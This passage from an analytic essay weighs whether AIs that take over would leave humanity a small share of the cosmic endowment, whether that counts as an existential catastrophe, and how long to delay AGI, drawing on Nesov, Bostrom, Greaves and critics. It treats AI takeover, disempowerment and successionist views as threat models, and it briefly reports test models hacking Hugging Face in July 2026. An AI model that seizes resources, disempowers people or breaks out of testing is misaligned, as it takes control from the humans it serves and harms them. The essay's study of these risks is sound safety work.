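The range in between is wide, from about a billionth of the AIs' resources to a tenth, but that does not make it likely. Suppose the fraction of its resources an AI would devote to humans is equally likely to fall in each factor-of-ten interval between 10⁻²⁰ and 1. The chance that it lies between a billionth and a tenth is then 40%, with a 55% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. If the lower limit is 10⁻¹² instead, the chance of the middle range rises to 67%. Nobody knows what the lower limit should be, so the calculation shows only that the middle range need not be improbable.

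A better reply is that an AI can care about people's lives without caring about their ambitions. An example from the commenter on Greenblatt's notes shows this. In it, an AI loses one unit of value for each human it kills, gains 10 for each star that humans use, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It will never give humans a star to expand into, because it gains 100 times as much by keeping the star, but it will give up something to avoid killing them.

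With these figures, the AI would not give up enough for humanity to survive. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion units, which it could make up with 8 million stars. If 10²² stars are in reach, each second of delay loses about 60,000 of them, so the AI would wait only about two minutes to spare humanity. It would have to value each person's life at about 21 stars to wait a month, which is long enough for people to survive. It could then value their lives a million times more without giving them any more stars than they need to stay alive. They would get a substantial share of the endowment only if the AI valued a star in human hands at more than 1,000 units instead of 10.

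Similarly, many people would refuse to kill a stranger for any amount of money but would not give a stranger half their income. An AI with strong scruples about killing and little interest in human plans would leave humanity a small share across a very wide range of values, so the upper edge does not have to be set precisely.

The lower edge is more worrying. Twenty-one stars per person is a tiny part of what the AI would own, but it is a lot to give up for one life, and many minds that cared somewhat about people would not give up that many. The commenter who called the outcome fragile is therefore right to fear for human survival. But an AI below the lower edge would leave humanity with nothing, so premise 5 would still be true.

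## Whether a small share would be a catastrophe

If AIs spared humanity, people might live better than anyone does today. According to premise 6, they would still have suffered a grave loss. Whether this is true depends on how much good humanity could have done with the rest of the endowment, and how much good AIs would do with it instead.

### What life would be like

Nesov expects a superintelligence to give people the best life that their small share of resources allows. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he adds that it would leave some problems for people to solve, since they need challenges of their own. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman says that people with a small share need not be confined to the solar system or to primitive technology, because AIs could spare them both restrictions while giving up little.

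A small share would limit how large a mind could become. A mind can think quickly only if its parts are close together. Light takes more than four years to travel between the Sun and the nearest star, so if a mind were spread across both, a signal from one half would take over eight years to bring back a reply from the other. To be both huge and fast, a mind has to gather matter around one star. AIs could bring that matter from elsewhere, but people on a small allotment could not.

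Population and length of life would also compete for the same energy. If humanity has a store of usable energy E, and N people each use power P, the store lasts for a time

T = E / NP.

If people could turn all of the Sun's mass into light as efficiently as a black hole does, they would get about 10⁴⁶ joules. That could support eight billion people for about 4 × 10²⁶ years at 100 watts each, which is enough to run a human body. The energy would last a millionth as long if the population were a million times larger, or if each of the eight billion grew into a mind that used a million times as much power.

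This limit is generous for a civilisation that stays the same size, but a growing one would reach it quickly. If energy use rose by 1% a year, the store would run out in about 5,700 years. The entire endowment holds about 10²² times as much energy, yet at the same rate of growth it would last only about 5,100 years longer, and people could not reach most of it in that time. Humanity would therefore have to stop growing at familiar rates whether or not it kept the galaxies, but without them it would lose the chance to become vastly larger first.

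### What AIs would count as preserving humanity

Nothing would guarantee that people lived comfortably, because the AIs would also decide what preserving humanity meant. One of Nesov's commenters mentions that Jeff Bezos recovered Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. The public got something out of his fortune but didn't get to choose what. The commenter suggests that AIs might similarly give people storage space for their brain scans.

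| What the AIs preserve | Do people now alive go on living? | Does human civilisation continue? |
|---|---|---|
| A living Earth | Yes | Yes |
| Shelters | Yes, if there is room for everyone | Yes, though on very little at first |
| Uploads | Disputed | Yes, as software |
| Stored records | No | Only if the AIs restart it |

Nesov thinks human civilisation might run as software across the universe, within its allotted share of computing power, rather than occupy any particular place. He also expects the AIs to make humanity harmless, perhaps by denying it direct access to the physical world. They could do this without tampering with anyone's mind, and people could still think about resisting and even work towards it. But such a society could be free in its internal affairs and still have no way to protect the machines it ran on.

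It is also unclear whether people would survive being uploaded. Another commenter, discussing cryonics with Nesov, says that a reconstruction with his memories but without his first-person experience would be more like a twin brother, and that he would care about it no more than about many other people he knows. If he is right about what matters in survival, AIs could kill every human by uploading them, even if human civilisation continued.

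By Greenblatt's estimates, keeping people as uploads would use far fewer resources than keeping their bodies alive. Storing records of them would presumably use even fewer. The AIs that cared least about people would therefore be the most likely to preserve them in a form many people would not accept as survival.

Comfort might not last, either. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz thinks humans would probably not survive long once AIs controlled a growing share of the world's resources. Nesov is more hopeful because he imagines AIs whose values do not drift. Premise 6 assumes he is right that humans would be comfortable, and concerns whether that would be enough.

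### A catastrophe in which nobody dies

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life too soon or permanently destroy most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. An existential catastrophe is an event that actually does this. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that Ord also treats extinction as only one of several threats to humanity's long-term future.

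A small share would be the kind of catastrophe that Bostrom calls flawed realisation. In these, humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning nearly the greatest feasible capabilities, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw later, which is premise 4. "Dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value is ever realised. If value is proportional to matter, people with a billionth of the endowment can realise only a billionth of the possible value, even if they are all happy.

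However, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include AIs built on Earth. On his definition, a small share for humans is a catastrophe only if the AIs use the rest poorly. His example is a future run by machines without conscious experience, which might be extremely wealthy but would arguably contain nobody to enjoy it. Nesov's definition of humanity's future leaves out AIs that human civilisation would not endorse. He and Bostrom could therefore agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

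Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) suggests a different test. It calls an outcome "terminal" if it kills people or does them permanent damage that leaves them far less able to live as they hope to, as a lifetime prison sentence does. By this test, someone who wants a long and happy life among friends loses nothing by living around one star, but the same limit is terminal for someone who hopes to become a mind as large as the AIs in charge, even if they live comfortably.

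Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes the idea more precise. An existential catastrophe, on the definition she finds most promising, is an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. "Large" might mean 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She measures the loss against immediate, painless extinction. If we give extinction a value of zero, and call the expected value V before the event and W after it, the event is a catastrophe when

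(V − W) / V > α,

where α is the chosen fraction. Greaves, too, counts AIs and other non-human beings that humanity brings about.

People could live through such a catastrophe without noticing it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has used AI to make itself permanent, while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. She would say the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, even if nobody else ever discovers that their rule is permanent. Similarly, people might enjoy their small share for thousands of years before anyone realised it could never grow.

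### How much value grows with resources

If humanity keeps a billionth of the endowment, about four of Nesov's galaxies, the value it loses depends on how much each extra galaxy adds once people already have some. The table compares three possibilities, each scaled so that the whole endowment is worth 100%. It leaves out the value of whatever the AIs do with the rest.

If value is linear in resources, a fraction x of the resources provides a fraction x of the possible value. If it is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in the number of stars adds about the same amount of value. If it levels off quickly, g galaxies might be worth g / (g + 1), so the first galaxy would provide half of all possible value.

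| Humanity's share | Linear | Logarithmic | Levels off after a few galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 part in 10²² | 1.4% | 4 parts in 10¹³ |
| One billionth (about four galaxies) | 1 part in 10⁹ | 59% | 80% |
| One tenth | 10% | 95% | Almost 100% |

If value is linear, humanity loses nearly all of it by keeping only a billionth. If value levels off quickly, humanity loses a fifth, which is not a catastrophe even at Greaves's lower threshold. Keeping only one star is a catastrophe in all three columns. Anyone who rejects premise 6 must therefore claim that value levels off within the share humans would actually get. If that share is one star, they must claim that the first star already provides most of the possible value.

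The usual argument for linear value is that a good life is just as good when there are many others like it. A happy child in a distant galaxy is no less happy because there are happy children here. Bostrom assumes, as a simplification, that two similar lives have twice the value of one. He estimates that the endowment could support at least 10⁵² digital lives of ordinary length. If humanity kept only one star, it could support about 10³⁰ of those lives, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, but about 10²² times as many would never exist.

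Someone who thinks value levels off might care less about the number of good lives than about whether great art, deep friendships, scientific understanding and many ways to live exist. Four galaxies could contain nearly all of these, and more galaxies would mostly repeat them. One of Nesov's commenters adds that most human wisdom traditions recommend balance and detachment from wanting more.

One way to test these intuitions is to imagine a choice between one galaxy for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of all 4 billion. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, the gamble is worth 4,000 galaxies. Many people would presumably still take the certain galaxy. But they might choose it because they dislike gambling with humanity's future, so their choice is only weak evidence that they think each additional galaxy matters less.

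Whether a small share would be a catastrophe also depends on what humanity could otherwise expect. Nesov's odds are 77% for a small share and 2% for a significant part of the endowment. Suppose that significant part counts as the whole and the remaining outcomes have no value. If value is linear, the future's expected value is about 2% of the maximum. Getting only a billionth of the endowment would wipe out 99.999995% of that, which would be an existential catastrophe. If value instead levels off after a few galaxies, so that a small share is worth 80% of the maximum, the expected value is 0.77 × 80% + 2%, or about 64%, and getting a small share would be better than expected.

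Classing every outcome as either a catastrophe or not can also hide large differences between bad outcomes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* asks whether less drastic improvements to civilisation's long-term course might be worth more than reducing existential risk, and describes a handover to AI as one moment at which the distribution of power could become permanent. If value is proportional to humanity's share, raising that share from a billionth to 1% would multiply the value by 10 million. But if AIs' galaxies are worthless, both shares would be existential catastrophes, so someone who tried only to prevent catastrophes would have no reason to prefer the larger one.

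### Whether people care about the galaxies

Shulman objects that most people care far more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. He says it is misleading to warn people that AI will almost certainly kill them when the more likely loss is of distant galaxies. He compares this to climate activists falsely claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everybody.

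Soares replies that he does expect people to die, but says that whether humanity ends up in an alien zoo, on a spare asteroid or nowhere matters little compared with securing the cosmic endowment. He disputes that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and those they love. He guesses that people who say this when asked would realise on reflection that they were mistaken.

Barnett, who elsewhere argues that AIs would negotiate with humans rather than fight, offers a thought experiment that supports Shulman. In one future, everyone alive lives another 100 years in a utopia and dies painlessly, and then conscious aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone lives two miserable years and dies painfully, and new humans replace them. Barnett suspects that most people would prefer the first, even though humanity dies out. They probably would, but this shows only that people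 would not give up their own lives and happiness for the species. A better test of premise 6 would make present lives equally good in both futures and ask whether our descendants or the aliens should have the galaxies. Many people might then choose their descendants.

In a thought experiment that Bostrom quotes, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end a history that might last another billion years. If he was right, people easily overlook losses in the distant future, which is a reason to distrust first reactions here.

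But Parfit's argument does not by itself support premise 6, because humanity's history would continue even if humanity got only a small share. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10¹⁶ lives, and even one star could support vastly more. Someone persuaded by Parfit that extinction is a disaster could still regard a small share as a success.

People can also care about both their lives and their control of the future. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and thinks a takeover would probably be an irreversible mistake even if it did not kill them. Shulman's objection is therefore a good guide to how people should describe the danger, but it does not settle how bad the loss would be. The objection would count for more if what is good for people depends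 on what they would want on reflection, because Soares's guess about what they would want would then have to be right.

### Whether AIs would use the endowment as well

Barnett's more fundamental objection is that if AIs replaced humans, a civilisation would remain to settle the galaxies, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave none. The AIs might also have lives as good as ours. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally, whatever their species, would then have no reason to want humans in charge. Barnett thinks that people who call this an existential catastrophe are usually expressing an attachment to the human species. He does not share that attachment, although he thinks it would be terrible if the people alive today were killed.

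Let r be the value of a galaxy in AI hands divided by its value in human hands, and s the share that humanity keeps. If value is linear, the endowment is then worth

s + (1 − s)r,

compared with 1 if humanity had kept everything. Since s is tiny, this is almost exactly r. The loss is 1 − r, so on Greaves's definition the small share is an existential catastrophe if r is below 0.5, or below 0.1 if we use the 90% threshold. If r is 1, the universe has lost nothing.

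In a comment under Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Barnett compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, a change few people now regret. He suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could likewise be good from an impartial point of view.

In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud uses the same history as a warning. The English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud considers what the change did to those who lost power, rather than what it did for everybody, as Barnett does. The aristocracy's decline is also easier to welcome because its power went to other people, whose lives improved. The comparison supports Barnett only if AIs could have good lives.

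Some writers, often called successionists, would welcome AIs as humanity's heirs. Daniel Faggella, for example, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future. If such an AI existed, humans who insisted on keeping the galaxies might be wasting them. But an AI would not be worthy just because it was powerful enough to take over. If human civilisation properly understood and endorsed a successor, Nesov would also count it as part of humanity's future. He and the successionists mainly disagree about AIs that humans would not endorse, and about how likely the first AGIs are to deserve endorsement.

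The most direct reply to Barnett is that AIs might have no experiences at all, in which case a galaxy full of them might be worth nothing. But Greaves points out that unconscious AIs could still create enormous numbers of other beings with good lives. Conscious AIs could also do badly, by creating little except monuments or by filling galaxies with misery. The value of the future would therefore depend mostly on what the AIs wanted to fill the universe with, and only partly on whether they were conscious themselves.

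Barnett answers that we know too little to assume that AIs would do worse than humans, and they might do much better. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human rule is obviously best. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that even Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. But ignorance does not make the two futures equally valuable on average. If there is a 50% chance that r is 0 and a 50% chance that it is 1, the expected loss is half the endowment. The expected loss would be zero only if the second possibility were an r of 2, meaning AIs that do twice as well as humans.

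People who care about conscious beings and have had time to learn what makes lives go well would presumably try to create good lives. AIs with unrelated aims would do so only by accident, unless satisfying any conscious being's preferences is good in itself. This is a weak reason to expect r to be below 1, because humans might also use the galaxies badly.

Other critics reject Barnett's starting point, arguing that people may care about their own civilisation's future without thinking it superior to every other, just as Welsh speakers can fight to save Welsh without claiming that it is better than English. Barnett compares replacement by AIs to one human generation replacing another. His critics reply that children share their parents' biology and much of their culture, so they carry on far more of what their parents valued than an AI might. He responds that people will also shape AIs, through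 human data and training.

The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, gives this loyalty a broader basis. He describes the future of humanity as a vast project, or network of overlapping projects, that people share. It includes the search for knowledge, the arts, the attempt to build a more just society, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. He thinks we owe the project some loyalty, and that even visitors from another planet who understood it would owe it respect.

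Loyalty seems to justify keeping a secure place for human civilisation, but it less clearly justifies taking 4 billion galaxies from conscious AIs that already exist and want them. Chin and colleagues mention the philosopher Sven Nyholm's point that controlling others can be wrong, as slavery is. However, a civilisation that never creates such AIs wrongs nobody, because there is no one to take the galaxies from. Loyalty is therefore a stronger reason not to create these AIs than to deprive them of resources afterwards.

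### Which moral views support premise 6

The table assumes that humans live well on their small share and cannot enlarge it.

| Moral view | Is premise 6 true? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| More good lives are always better, and AIs would create few | True | Nearly all the possible good lives are missing |
| More good lives are always better, and AIs would create as many | False | The total is about the same |
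| Value levels off within the small share | False | Humanity already has nearly everything worth having |
| Self-government matters for its own sake | True | People never again decide their long-run future |
| People owe loyalty to the human project | Open | The project might thrive on little matter, or need room and independence |
| Only effects on particular people count | Open | Those people would have good lives, but might want longer or larger ones |
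| Preventing suffering comes first | Open | Either civilisation might contain more suffering |
| It would be better if no more people existed | False | Fewer human lives are no loss |

Someone who values self-government can accept premise 6 without caring about the galaxies. On this view, people with a small share would be no better off if the universe contained only one star, because they would still lack a say in their future. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that calling permanent disempowerment existential involves judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent.

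On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, in practice those alive now. This seems to make premise 6 false, but Bostrom argues that mature technology could give people potentially unlimited lifespans, and that how much life they had would then be proportional to the resources they control. If 8 billion people divided a billionth of the endowment equally, each would have about 1,250 stars. If they shared only the Sun, their bodies could still run for 4 × 10²⁶ years. On this view, premise 6 is therefore true only if someone alive today would be much worse off with no more than that.

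A suffering-focused view could support either answer. Greaves notes that people who give very high priority to reducing suffering are less likely to consider human extinction bad. They might also be glad that humans never filled the galaxies. But AIs would fill them instead, and if those AIs created many miserable minds, losing the endowment to them would be terrible. Mogensen mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life. On his view, premise 6 is false, but there is also no reason to welcome a conscious AI civilisation.

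People who are unsure which of these views is right have another reason to regret a small share. Bostrom argues that because we may be deeply confused about what is valuable, it is very important to preserve our ability to recognise value and steer the future towards it. With only a small share, people could spend a million years working out what mattered and then be unable to act on it outside that share. AIs that were wiser than people and cared about the answer could act on it for them, but minimal alignment requires only that AIs care about keeping humanity alive.

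## What the argument implies about how fast to build AGI

If keeping only a small share would be a grave loss, people have a reason to delay AGI until they could keep more. Premise 7 is that they would lose little by waiting compared with what they stand to keep. This is plainly true if the loss is counted in galaxies. It is less clear once we consider that humanity could meet some other disaster while it waits, and that nearly everyone alive today would die during a long wait.

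### Ten years or a thousand

Most arguments about when to build AGI compare a few years with a few decades. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov says this is the wrong timescale for anyone who takes the future of humanity seriously. Waiting 1,000 years loses about one part in 5 million of the endowment. If humanity now has a 2% chance of keeping the endowment, waiting would be worthwhile even if it raised that chance only to 2.0000004%, as long as nothing else went wrong in the meantime.

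Nesov does not say what people should do with the 1,000 years. They might learn to align AIs, or become wiser and more intelligent themselves. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, have suggested genetically engineering a team of geniuses to guide the world through the transition. If such work succeeded in 50 years, nobody would need to wait 1,000. Nesov's figure shows that astronomy sets no deadline, and is not an estimate of how long the work would take.

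### Whether a world that could pause would be safe

Opponents of a pause fear that an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might destroy humanity during it. Nesov replies that a world able to stop everyone from building AGI could probably prevent other man-made disasters too. He calls the objection self-defeating, because the harder a pause is to arrange, the more capable a world must be to arrange it.

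An example with made-up numbers shows how this inference works. Suppose half of all possible civilisations are good at cooperating and face a 0.01% risk each year of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. The other half are bad at it and face a 0.2% risk. A civilisation that doesn't know which kind it is has a 52% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Now suppose that 60% of good cooperators manage a pause, but only 5% of bad ones do. Then 92% of the civilisations that pause are good cooperators, and one that has paused can raise its estimate of surviving to 85%. If 40% of bad cooperators managed a pause instead of 5%, the estimate would rise only to 60%.

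Even a badly coordinated world could manage a partial pause. A few willing countries could sign a treaty, or a government could ban civilian AGI and exempt its army. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He warns that the work might then move to less scrupulous developers or into the military. A partial pause would be little evidence that the world could prevent a nuclear war, and it could make AGI more dangerous when it came.

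A brief pause is weak evidence too. Companies might stop for six months after a frightening accident and then carry on as before. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a pause must have less than a 0.07% chance of failing in any one year. A pause could also become harder to enforce over time. Bostrom points out that if chips and algorithms kept improving, superintelligence might eventually run on consumer hardware, which nobody could govern. In the forum discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter replies that a real pause would stop work on chips and algorithms as well. Stopping that work would solve the problem, but governments would have to control much more of the economy.

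Coercion might produce a complete and lasting pause. But a country that bombed every rival's data centres would have shown that it was strong, which doesn't mean it would be good at keeping the peace. It might also suppress other dangers, but its rule could become permanent, and humanity could lose its future to a tyranny instead of to AIs. The same commenter replies that governments already restrict nuclear material and chemical weapons without a world tyranny, and that large data centres are no harder to control right now. This is a fair answer for the next few years, while training the best models takes enormous buildings, but it may not hold for centuries.

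Skill at stopping AGI might also not carry over to other dangers. Inspectors who could find every large data centre might still miss a small laboratory making a deadly virus. And the inference applies only to pauses that succeed. Bostrom mentions that a failed campaign could discredit the people who gave the warning or intensify the race, so someone can oppose the campaign without contradicting themselves. Nesov's inference is therefore a better reason to continue a voluntary, worldwide pause that has already lasted decades than to expect an attempt to start one to go well.

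### When waiting pays

Let p₀ be the chance of a good outcome if people build AGI now, and p the chance if they build it after T years. If other existential risks have a probability h of destroying humanity's future in any one year, waiting pays when

p × (1 − h)ᵀ > p₀.

The table uses h = 0.1%. All its figures are illustrative, though the 2% matches Nesov's estimate of the chance that humanity gets a significant part of the endowment.

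| Chance of a good outcome now | Chance after waiting | Length of wait | Chance of surviving the wait | Overall chance if people wait | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1,000 years | 37% | 18% | Yes |
| 50% | 80% | 50 years | 95% | 76% | Yes |
| 50% | 80% | 1,000 years | 37% | 29% | No |

In both cases, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving the 1,000-year wait. The wait can still be worthwhile for someone who starts with a 2% chance of success, because it multiplies the chance of success afterwards by 25. For someone who starts at 50%, it multiplies that chance by only 1.6. They could never justify waiting 1,000 years, since even certain success afterwards would leave an overall chance of 37%, but they could justify waiting up to about 470 years to reach 80%.

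Nesov's case for a very long wait therefore rests mostly on his low estimate. That estimate is the least plausible of his figures, but the conclusion still holds with a more moderate one. If the chance of success after 1,000 years is 50%, waiting is the better choice for anyone who puts the present chance below 18%.

The pause inference matters more to people who are already fairly hopeful. If a world able to pause could reduce its other risks to 0.01% a year, the overall chance in the last row would be 72%, and the 1,000-year wait would improve the odds. Waiting helps in that row as long as the other risks stay below 0.047% a year. For someone who starts at a 2% chance and expects to reach 50%, the threshold is 0.32% a year, so Nesov could be wrong about the other dangers and still be right to wait.

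The formula compares two dates, but people could reconsider every year. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) studies this choice. His rule, as Bostrom summarises it, is to build AGI once the proportional gain in safety from waiting another year no longer exceeds that year's risk of another disaster. At h = 0.1%, a civilisation with a 50% chance of success should wait another year only if it expects to raise that chance above 50.05%. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. For example, a civilisation that starts with a 98% chance of success and expects to reach 100% should wait no more than about 20 years.

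### Bostrom's life-expectancy model

Bostrom also weighs the risk of building AI against the danger of waiting, but he counts only people who already exist. He leaves for later work both future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and trade between superintelligences. He does not define AGI and superintelligence precisely because he thinks the difference doesn't affect his argument. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without superintelligence everyone now alive will die within decades.

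His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

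1,400 × (1 − x) > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumption that superintelligence would defeat ageing. If people gained only 20 years, living 60 more instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and let r be the rate at which the risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

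(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk falls to 18.6%. That would take 8 months from a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. Waiting longer would reduce the risk further, but about 2.5% of people would die during each year of delay, which would outweigh the gain.

Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour short waits. If research halved the risk each year, people who initially faced a 50% risk would wait 3.9 years and launch when it had fallen to 3.4%. If research removed only 1% of the risk each year, they would launch at once, because waiting would hardly reduce the risk.

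### What the fuller models change

Bostrom adds three complications. He discounts each year of life by 3% for every year people must wait for it, assumes life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and gives extra years less value for people who already have many. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | Risk 20% now, falling 10% a year | Risk 50% now, falling 10% a year | Risk 80% now, falling 1% a year |
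|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 14.3 years |
| Later years count for less | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 75.8 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 27.1 years |
| Each extra year matters less | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 31.7 years |

Most of the waits are short by Nesov's standards and end with a launch that is still very dangerous. In the last row, people would launch with a 21% risk of killing everyone in the middle case and a 58% risk in the worst case.

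Bostrom also thinks that researchers will make their fastest progress on safety just after AGI becomes technically possible, when they can test the real system and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once people have AGI, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause between having AGI and deploying it is 9 months if the risk is 20% today, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If people could also bring AGI forward, the best policy at either level of risk would be to skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years before deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

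In Bostrom's model of safety testing, people shorten the pause before launch if the AI keeps passing and lengthen it if the AI keeps failing. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and people do not know how dangerous it will be, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

Better medicine would favor a longer pause. If death rates fell to 1/1,400 a year without superintelligence, the best pause in this scenario would lengthen from 2.2 years to 7.4 for someone who puts today's risk at 80%. If people discounted later years by 1.5% instead of 3%, it would be 22 years. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the pause, because people who are old, sick or miserable have less to lose and less time to wait.

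The policy of moving quickly and then pausing has two weaknesses. First, Bostrom himself puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, so without an agreement a rival would probably catch up before a 1.3-year pause ended. Second, his models assume that AGI cannot take over until someone launches it. In one version, the yearly death rate doubles as soon as AGI exists, for example because people use such systems to make bioweapons. This shortens the best pauses, but the AI itself is still no threat before launch. However, the models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, and Nesov's rival species would exist as soon as developers had built AGI, whether or not they had released it.

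### Criticisms and replies

Bostrom says he is examining only the person-affecting view. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this statement a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the recklessness of his conclusions while others use them to justify racing ahead. Häggström thinks Bostrom must answer for publishing this analysis now and postponing the one that includes future generations, since a misaligned superintelligence may arrive before he publishes the second.

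In the forum discussion, Bostrom says he does not necessarily endorse the person-affecting view. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views each get some votes, and thinks it is worth working out what each view implies. His earlier papers did the same for the view that counts everyone who might ever live. Oliver Habryka accepts that such exercises can be useful, but objects that Bostrom often leaves out the condition, for example when he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is true only if future people do not count.

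Habryka also argues that if earlier generations had followed this view, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in future millennia. Habryka agrees, but says that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends once everyone alive has had a happy life. He is right, and even a little concern for the future makes a large difference. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. People who waited that long could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

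Jan Kulveit makes the related objection that, besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel out. His reply does not address the wish for the world to continue, which he says belongs in the analysis he has postponed.

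Häggström thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anybody built superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Kulveit likewise objects that Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom replies that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. This defends his calculation but does not show who may act on it. One patient can refuse surgery while others accept it, but nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

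Average life expectancy also doesn't show who gains. Another commenter points out that if only 3,000 billionaires got the extra centuries, the average would rise by about four and a half hours, too little to justify almost any risk. The commenter who rebuilt Bostrom's model notes that killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Bostrom replies that the simple model shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He adds that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people at random differently from letting technology advance.

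The commenter cousin_it worries about fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to a few people who control an obedient AI. The worst outcome in Bostrom's models is death. If worse fates were at all likely, even people who cared only about themselves would have a reason to wait longer.

### Cryonics and other ways to survive the wait

People alive today would lose much less by waiting if they could survive until AGI was safe. The commenter quetzal_rainbow points out that Bostrom's argument works equally well for cryonics. For someone who expects to die during a pause, cryonics with a 3% chance of working offers about the same hope as launching superintelligence at a 97% risk, without endangering anyone else.

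Nesov thinks the low interest in cryonics suggests that few people seriously want AGI in order to live longer. Those who do want this could consistently refuse to be frozen only if they expected future technology to stop ageing but not to recover a frozen mind. In the discussion under his post, he argues that a superintelligence would have to infer the mind from the positions of the brain's atoms, rather than thaw the brain and restart it. He expects structures such as synapses to leave traces even after severe damage. He also thinks storage could survive hard times, since the containers need more liquid nitrogen only every few days or perhaps every couple of weeks.

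A sceptic in the same discussion doubts that anyone would maintain the containers through upheaval. If storage had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, a frozen person would have a 95% chance of lasting 50 years but only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000. Even perfect storage would not help someone who thinks the revived mind would be a copy.

Low demand for cryonics is also weak evidence about what people want. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that today's methods already preserve people well enough, and he attributes the low demand partly to social obstacles and the prospect of being cut off from one's society. But if people don't want to live for centuries, they would also gain less from AGI. As counterevidence, he cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which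 means they valued more life even in poor health.

Cryonics does not remove the reason to hurry if Nesov's own odds are right. He puts the risk of extinction at 20%, so a selfish person who expected to die during the pause would have about an 80% chance of a long life if people launched AGI now. Cryonics would have to work more than 80% of the time to be the better bet. Cryonics is therefore a good reply to people who would accept an enormous risk, but not to people who think the risk is modest.

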